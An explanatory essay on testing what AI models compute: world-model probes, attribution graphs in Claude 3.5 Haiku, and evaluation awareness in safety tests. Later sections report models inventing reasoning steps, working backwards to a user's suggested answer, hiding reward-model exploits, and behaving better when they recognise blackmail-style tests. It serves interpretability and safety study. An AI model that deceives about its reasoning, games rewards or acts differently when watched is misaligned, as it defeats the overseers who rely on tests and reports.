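Here m1 and m2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would also learn something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

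Their *inductive bias probe* examines how the network generalises when it learns something new:

1. Choose the state that should matter. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further.
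4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

A tester could label each intersection on the street grid 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on some labelled routes, and check whether it gives the two routes to F the same label. The paper calls agreement within a state R-IB and disagreement between states D-IB. The tester needs both measures, because a network that gives every route the same label has perfect R-IB.

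Orbital states vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers compared the network with a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even though the researchers had given it 1% of the true forces. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the predicted forces. Five samples gave five formulas, including these:

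| Source | Force is proportional to | Effect of a greater distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | m1·m2 / r² | Doubling it cuts the force to a quarter |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) | None |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) | The force swings between positive and negative |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) | None |

A simple model that received the true masses and distances led to Newton's law in all five samples.

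The predictions clearly did not follow Newton's law, but the claim that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample is too strong. All five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions. If each draw gives a different formula, the most likely reason is that no simple formula fits the predictions.

The comparison was also uneven because the network could not work out a planet's mass from its positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun. To compensate, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, whose motions do reveal the masses, and the network again did not recover Newton's law. So the missing information about mass probably does not fully explain the failure.

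### Whether fine-tuning changes what it measures

Fine-tuning alters the network's weights, so a poor result may reflect information the network lost during the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict the force. It recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90 in systems unlike those in training. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had led the network to discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and to rely on constants such as mass.

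Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that a fine-tuned network appeared accurate in a supernova simulation where the original networks predicted poorly.

A readout shows that information about the force is available, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, a researcher has to edit the information and see the output change, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position.

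Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) agree in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network failed to learn Newton's law, and attribute this to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the released network, a linear readout of these codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. This need not contradict Internò and colleagues' finding, because later layers of a network can compute what cannot be read directly from its input codes.

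Liu and colleagues then trained networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, readouts recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so choosing by predictive score would have favoured the more Keplerian network over the more Newtonian one.

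The result with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that predicts well from two positions must calculate something close to the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose checking that an apparent world model is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task, a check the two-position network would have difficulty passing.

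An ellipse correctly describes an orbit as long as only two bodies matter. If a passing star disturbed the orbit, a network that only continues ellipses would predict the orbit incorrectly, while one that had learned how forces combine could adjust. A test of how a network responds to changed inputs should therefore include a passing star.

The probe can also miss useful knowledge. Vafa and colleagues applied it to networks trained on the board game Othello. Their pretrained transformer scored no better on R-IB than one with no previous training (0.70 against 0.71), and worse on D-IB. But when both were then trained to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other. They also found that networks tended to treat different boards alike when the legal next moves were the same. This does not prove that the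 networks fail to represent the board, since the taxi network stores intersections with the same legal turns close together and can still tell them apart.

### Whether small networks represent large ones

Each of these networks learned from a single kind of sequence. A large language model trains on text about Newton's law and city maps as well as on examples of both, so it may fail differently.

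Vafa and colleagues tried small versions of their tests on language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle involving three people, but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, but were not told that these values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the remaining positions were poor.

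These models could all state Newton's law if asked, so the second test measured whether they recognised when to apply it. They are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so neither result necessarily holds for those.

Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk network coped with adversarial detours 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the large one. The training routes made a bigger difference than size did. Training data also mattered in Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Expert play and shortest routes leave out most of the possible games and routes, much as river records leave out warm days without sunshine.

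### Auditing a model against a simulator

Orbits and streets are convenient test cases because a tester can change anything and calculate the correct result. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes extending this approach to real engineering and scientific cases. Software would turn an observation, such as a photograph of a metal bracket, into a simulation with a shape, a material and a load. The tester would then change one physical parameter at a time, rerun the simulation, and compare the result with the trained model's prediction for the same change.

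Consider a bracket that is a simple bar fixed to a wall at one end. A load F at the other end bends it by

d = F·L³ / (3·E·I)

where L is its length, E the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the shape of its cross-section. Engineers usually make longer brackets thicker, so a model trained on brackets in use might learn that long ones bend no more than short ones. Held-out photographs would show the same pattern. In an audit, the tester doubles the length and keeps the thickness fixed. The simulator predicts eight times as much bending, which exposes the mistake. Replacing steel with aluminium, which is about a third as stiff, should nearly triple it.

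The paper is a proposal and reports no audits. Wi and Steinschneider's test of river models under 4 °C of warming was a limited audit that changed one variable, as was the climate model comparison with warmer seas. Both show that the simulator itself can be in doubt.

Wilke lists several further risks. Some changes describe objects that could not exist, so someone must filter them out. The software's estimates of material and load need checking against physical measurements. A simulator is trustworthy only for cases like those on which engineers have validated it. Beyond that range, Wilke would use it only as a rough guide to the direction and size of an effect, which might still be enough for a sign test.

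If the trained model takes photographs as input, the tester also needs a picture of the altered bracket, and the picture may not show a change in load or steel grade.

### Where no simulator exists

For many tasks, nobody can build a simulator that produces the correct answers, but a tester can sometimes find a substitute for part of it. Written rules are the easiest substitute. For example, a tester can check a language model that advises families on state benefits against a program that applies the regulations, changing the income or the number of children and recalculating the entitlement each time.

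Experiments can also show how a real system responds to its inputs. The jar tests measured how water responds to a dose of alum, and clinical trials measure how patients respond to a drug, but each covers only the inputs and ranges that someone tried. If several imperfect simulators exist, the tester can use the responses on which they agree, provided they agree for independent reasons. The tester also needs inputs that can be changed separately. It is easy to change only a bracket's length but hard to change only a letter's tone, because making a letter more polite usually makes it longer.

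Some responses have no true value to simulate, such as how much an applicant's spelling should affect a loan recommendation. In that case, the expected result has to come from the bank's policy.

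## Tracing the computation inside a language model

When Beckmann and colleagues examined the taxi network, they knew what to look for, because a route planner has to keep track of the taxi's position. Researchers seldom have such a clear idea of what a large language model computes to reach an answer. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers on a method that requires fewer assumptions about what the model computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

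### From neurons to an attribution graph

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position using artificial neurons. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The method deals with this in five steps:

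1. *Replace.* The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. It is built from *features*, units that are nearly all inactive at any given token, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
2. *Correct.* For one particular prompt, they add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, and they copy the attention patterns from the real model. The corrected version gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, though it may get there differently.
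3. *Trace.* They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting network of nodes and links is an *attribution graph*.
4. *Simplify.* They keep only the most influential nodes, label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group similar features by hand. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
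5. *Intervene.* They suppress or swap groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The calculation in the third step is a multiplication:

contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5, and from a "name a capital" feature with activity 3 and weight 0.4. Their contributions, activity times weight, are 2.0 and 1.2. If an error node contributes another 0.3, the total is 3.5, and about 9% of it is unexplained.

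Lindsey and colleagues found a graph much like this when they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step path. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way.

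### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of the method because the researchers could measure a feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They did not have to guess its meaning from a few texts. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main kinds of path:

| Path | What it takes from the prompt | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One number near 36, one near 60 | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
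| Last digit | One number ends in 6, one in 9 | Look up 6 + 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together, the two results determine the answer. If the rough path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. The model doesn't have to represent a carried 1, because the estimate already accounts for the full size of both numbers. The real graph is more complicated, with another path of intermediate precision.

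The lookup step is there because a feature can do only a limited calculation. It adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Let p(a) be the input it gets from the first number and q(b) the input from the second, so that the total is g(a, b) = p(a) + q(b). A feature that detects a sum of 5 must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

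because both sides contain the same four terms. If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right does too, and the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum.

To test the account, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path largely intact, and suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence that the researchers understand exactly what each path calculates.

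The "6 + 9" feature was also active in texts that contain no sum, such as a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year that comes next in the text. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year became 1998. Haiku therefore uses the feature for addition in general and has not just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

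### An unfamiliar method that works

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph shows no sign of this schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation was therefore not faithful, meaning that it did not describe what the model had computed. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

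The method Haiku actually uses is unfamiliar but not implausible. What people know about addition determines which answers are right, but not how they must be computed. Schools teach carrying because it suits people working with pencil and paper. Both parts of Haiku's method are sound. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and once that digit is known, an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify the sum.

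Violating a law of arithmetic, such as a + b = b + a, would be a better reason to call a mechanism implausible. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier findings that some language models were good at ordinary addition but violated this law. A tester can check for such violations without looking inside the model.

The mechanism still matters for predicting mistakes. Someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 gets 85. A model with Haiku's method would also get 85 if its rough estimate were 88, so this error alone would not distinguish the two methods. But forgetting the carry only causes errors in sums that have one, while a poor estimate could also cause an error in 31 + 52, which has no carry. The methods should also differ on long numbers. For a sum of about a million, the estimate would have to be within 5, or 0.0005%, so Haiku would need something more than a rough estimate.

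### Many narrow rules, or one mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of four open models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in that study that the models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by following a general algorithm or memorising every answer. The bag is a large collection of narrow rules that each add a little support to some answers.

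For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B was active because the result lay between 150 and 180. If another neuron is active when the result ends in 8, the two together narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and neurons that follow other rules can make 158 more likely than the other two. Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four operations and matched 91% of them to a rule of this kind. The criterion was lenient, since a neuron needed only about 60% overlap with a rule to count.

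Switching neurons off gave stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

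Later work suggests that some of these rules belong to a more orderly system. *Circuit Tracing* showed how simple rules feed into more specific ones in a "graph of heuristics". Other researchers found that language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises this work and notes that the models use the helix when they add.

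Calendar questions provide surprising evidence for a shared mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so it could in principle move six places round it. Instead, it computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

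These neurons fall into clusters that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, including 2, 5 and 10. A neuron that responds to even sums is part of a systematic code for numbers, although it looks like a narrow rule on its own. To confirm that the model uses this code, the researchers asked it which month is four months after March and changed the encoded sum from 7 to 6, aiming to change the answer from July to June. Interventions like this generally worked, but only when the researchers amplified the signal tenfold, so other parts of the model probably also contribute.

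Not all models add in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and warned that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on addition developed circular representations when numbers were split over several tokens, but when each number was one token, this depended on details of the training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that did develop an explicit carry after training only on multiplication in a suitable format.

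The choice of method also affects what researchers find. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules by looking for patterns that people recognise. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea to comparisons of quantities with units, and cautions that its methods do not identify a unique mechanism. More than one explanation may therefore fit the same evidence.

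### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's case studies are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Much of the model's computation escapes the transcoder:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
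| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs | A small 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Same next token as the original, with no error nodes added | The same 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |

The 50% figure comes from prompts on which the small model was right but not very confident, so it would probably be higher on easy text. Error nodes can also hide a whole mechanism. In a misspelled request for malicious code, nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

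The original method also takes the attention patterns as given. If a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked the text after that letter. It does not show how the model picked out 1945, which is the more important question.

The interventions are a weaker check than they may seem. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. They mainly checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. When they compared the stand-in with Haiku itself more systematically, the two responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

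High scores for a circuit can also mislead, because finding the parts that matter is easier than explaining them. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study in which the circuits that researchers had interpreted scored only 0.21 on a similar scale, where 1 would be a full account.

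Interpreting the graphs is also slow. A trained researcher may spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but interventions take more time. At one to two hours each, tracing the 5,000 reworded school problems in GSM-Symbolic would take one person two and a half to five years. At the same success rate, this would give a satisfying account of about 1,250 of them. Each graph also explains only one output token, while a written solution may have a hundred or more.

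Lindsey and colleagues caution that a safety audit using the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so an audit that found nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

### What newer tools have added

The gap around attention has narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The research group OpenMOSS went further by also replacing the attention layers with more readable parts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now produces such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Anthropic was still building tools for this problem in May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al.) introduced a way to inspect attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer.

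More people can also use the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended it. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators; for one model, computing a graph took 46 minutes on average. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping and labelling, but tests this on one model and a small set of tasks.

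Transcoders are improving more slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compared a new design with existing ones on 100 prompts, using two scores from *Circuit Tracing*. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from readable sources rather than error nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. The new design scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 for a simpler design.

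The two scores differ so much because losses compound along a path. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at every step, after five steps only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence leads back to the prompt. Even with the best design in this comparison, more than a third of the influence on the output starts at nodes that nobody can interpret.

### Whether written reasoning matches the computation

Haiku gave its account of the carried 1 after it had answered, so the account can't have helped produce the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer could be part of the computation, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues.

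Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of such reasoning in Haiku:

- *A faithful case.* The model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it did so by working out the square root of 64, as it wrote.
- *An invented calculation.* The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot readily compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Because the graphs are incomplete, the researchers could not rule one out.
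- *Working backwards.* The model faced the same cosine, but the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

To check the last case, they changed the suggested answer. The model's reasoning changed to reach the new suggestion, while in the square root problem it kept reaching the correct answer whatever the user suggested. This test needs only inputs and outputs, and takes much less work than building a graph. The graph also shows how the suggestion reached the answer, though not why the model attended to the suggestion.

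These are three hand-picked prompts, but larger studies have found similar results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues reported the same in 2025 for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. Written reasoning that omits such a hint is incomplete, but the steps the model did write may still have affected its answer.

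In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested the effect of written steps directly, using two-, four- and six-digit addition problems. Dalton compared three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training. The first had learned from example answers, the second also from preferences between answers, and the third also from rewards for correct answers.

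Dalton could easily read carries from the internal values of the first and third versions of the model, with similar accuracy for both. To test whether the model used the carries, he exchanged internal values between the problems in each of 64 pairs, chosen so that a changed carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One technique produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of the pairs in the first version and 12.5% in the third, and another technique never did. Either the model does not use the carry in the form that Dalton could read, or he intervened in the wrong places.

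The written carry had a clearer effect. When Dalton blocked the third version's attention to a written step with a carry, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked a random step. He also gave each version's reasoning to the other two. All three answered more accurately with the third version's reasoning than with the first's or second's, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than which version read it.

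A written "carry the 1" can therefore be a real step in a long sum, even though it was a false description of how Haiku added 36 and 59. Dalton does not claim to show that the reasoning is faithful. A model may depend on every step it writes and still be influenced by something it leaves out, such as a hint from the user.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Some people think evaluators should ignore mechanism. The best-known argument for this is Alan Turing's, from 1950. He argued that we can't observe other people's thoughts but accept from what they say and do that they think, and he proposed judging machines by the same standard. The psychologist John B. Watson had already argued in 1913 that a science of the mind should study only observable behaviour, because different observers can check it.

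Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that this standard cannot support claims that a model reasons or understands. Other people share our biology and grew up as we did, so we have more evidence about them than their behaviour, but behaviour is all we have for a machine. Many mechanisms can produce the same output. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Konigsberg concludes that no test of outputs alone can distinguish reasoning from memorising.

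This is true in principle, but a model may be too small to store the table. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, which a language model could store. For numbers of up to six digits, it needs a trillion, far more than the number of weights in a model such as Olmo-3-7B. If such a model reliably adds random six-digit numbers, its behaviour and size show that it cannot be looking up each answer, but not whether it carries digits or combines the sum's approximate size with its last digit.

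Konigsberg's own examples also rely on behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, which suggested that they were turning the object in their minds. Konigsberg also counts reworded benchmark questions as evidence about process, though these too record only answers. His case is strongest against relying on a single score. He recommends tests on which different mechanisms would fail in different ways, which anyone who studies only behaviour could accept.

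Evidence about mechanism depends on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect of an intervention on the model's output as the most important check on an attribution graph. Behavioural tests alone can settle some claims. For example, a tester can find out whether Haiku adds two-digit numbers correctly by trying every pair, without using an attribution graph.

Looking inside a model is more useful when its output doesn't show which step went wrong. Llama-3.1-8B often gave the wrong answer when asked, for example, which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the internal values from questions like this and inserted them into ordinary sums. In 63% of cases the model then output the correct total, which is 30 for this example, so the addition had worked and the error came from converting the total into a month.

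A model may also have learned to conceal something. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and to avoid mentioning them. They found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the chat format. One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. In one example, suppressing the feature and related ones cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which of millions of features to examine.

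## Safety tests that the model recognises

In a well-known kind of safety test, a language model handles email for a fictional company and finds messages that it could use for blackmail. If it doesn't blackmail anyone, that may be because blackmail harms people, or because the emails looked fake and the model has learned to behave well in tests. The model gets the same score either way, but only the first explanation gives much reason to expect good behaviour in a real office.

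Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. The term means only that something in the model's computation or output differs between the two, and doesn't imply consciousness. A model whose good behaviour depends on that difference is relying on a shortcut.

A made-up example shows how badly this could mislead a developer. Suppose two models each recognise 80% of test scenarios as tests and mistake 10% of real situations for tests.

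| | Failures when it recognises a test | Failures otherwise | Failures in the tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Second model | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.1% |

The second model's test result is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, the same as the first model's, but the second model fails more than three times as often in real use. To tell the two models apart, a tester could present the same situation once as a test and once as real, and check whether the model behaves the same way both times. This would be a "no change" metamorphic test, but the model may also recognise the staged "real" situation as a test.

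### Signs of recognition

The simplest sign that a model recognises a test is suspicion in the reasoning it writes before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, expressed such suspicion in about 13% of test transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in many runs of three extreme scenarios (blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes), so Anthropic withheld the full results. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, the company adds that Haiku probably also recognised these tests when it didn't say so.

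To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, researchers train a *probe*, a readout of the model's internal values like the one for the force on a planet. They choose its weights so that it scores high on transcripts of tests and low on transcripts of ordinary use. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

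A probe can detect a distinction that the model's answers don't reveal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that Gemma2-9B's accuracy at distinguishing tests from deployment fell from 57.5% to 33.8% when a set of questions was reworded. A probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded questions. But the paper also found that much apparent recognition was a response to format. When transcripts of one kind were put into the format of the other, the best AUROC from the models' own judgements was only 0.622. A probe could also learn to detect a test's layout without detecting whether the model treats it as a test.

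*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal values in words and another to reconstruct the values from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to treat a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful description, so the researchers also checked their case studies with independent methods.

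None of these signs shows that recognition affects behaviour. A researcher can test whether it does by weakening the internal signal and running the safety test again.

### Weakening the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 and published the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report a developer issues with a new model. It was Anthropic's first system card to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation.

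The researchers first looked at how the model's features (internal units like those described in the previous section) changed during training. Transformer reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. These features were also active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail.

Next, the researchers suppressed these features by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal values as it runs. In its simplest form, the calculation is

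h′ = h − α·v

where h stands for the internal values, v is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets how strongly to suppress it. They then measured how often the model said that it suspected a test, and how often it misbehaved. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, gives these figures:

| | Unaltered model | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated suspicion of a test | 80% | 0–40% |
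| Misaligned behaviour | 0% | 1–9% |

The ranges presumably reflect different choices of what to suppress. The unaltered model's perfect score depended partly on internal signals connected with fakery or AI safety, since suppressing them lowered the score. The altered model still behaved well in at least 91% of runs, so either its good behaviour also had other causes or the suppression was incomplete.

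Anthropic replied that evaluation awareness explained part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models, and that the mechanism might be less sinister than it sounds. For example, a model might treat an implausible email as implausible without trying to impress its examiners. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, was more cautious and could not rule out that awareness accounted for some of the low deception rates it had measured (Fortune, 2025).

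The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognition was not the main cause, because the model also improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use. This evidence is useful, but it relies on a person's judgement of what the model could detect, and probes sometimes pick up differences that people would miss.

### What the intervention also changes

Suppressing a signal that a model uses to recognise tests can also affect its other abilities. A feature for suspicious content, for instance, should also help the model spot fraudulent invoices in ordinary work. Without that feature, the model might misbehave because it is worse at detecting deception, even if it had never treated the situation as a test.

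Steering vectors made by comparing two sets of texts have a similar problem. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, one for "this is a test" and one for "someone could get hurt". The average state is (3, 2) for test texts and (1, 1) for ordinary ones, because safety tests are often about harm. Then

v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1)

and subtracting v lowers both numbers. If the altered model misbehaves more often, the cause could be weaker recognition of tests or weaker recognition of harm.

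Researchers often repeat the experiment with random directions as a control. If random directions have no effect, general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the original result, but the control cannot distinguish between two meanings mixed in one vector. Comparing test texts with ordinary texts on equally serious subjects would be a better check.

An experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, provides some evidence for this concern. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports that suppressing signals for tests and monitoring made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. If the model had been hiding its own aims during tests, deception and power-seeking would have been more likely to emerge than cooperation with misuse. The results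 could be explained at least as well by the suppression weakening the model's sense of harm.

A null result is also hard to interpret. It may mean that recognition is harmless, or that the researchers chose the wrong signal or steered too weakly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering a single layer hardly changed the models' behaviour. Steering several layers at once in models with about 8 billion weights changed their behaviour on three tasks, while steering in random directions had no effect.

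Choosing the strongest of several signals can instead exaggerate its effect, because the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic says that suppressing one vector, labelled "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. That vector may have stood out because it best matched the model's recognition of tests, but noise may also have inflated the result. Repeating the experiment with the same vector on new scenarios would show how much of the effect remains.

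A model can clearly distinguish tests from real use internally without this having a large effect on its behaviour. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal values could largely separate tests from real use, but that awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traced the distinction through the training stages of the open model Olmo. It was present before any training as an assistant, grew during the next stage and then stayed stable. The effects of steering kept growing after that, which probe accuracy alone would not have shown.

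### System cards in autumn 2026

Newer models recognise tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released in November, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

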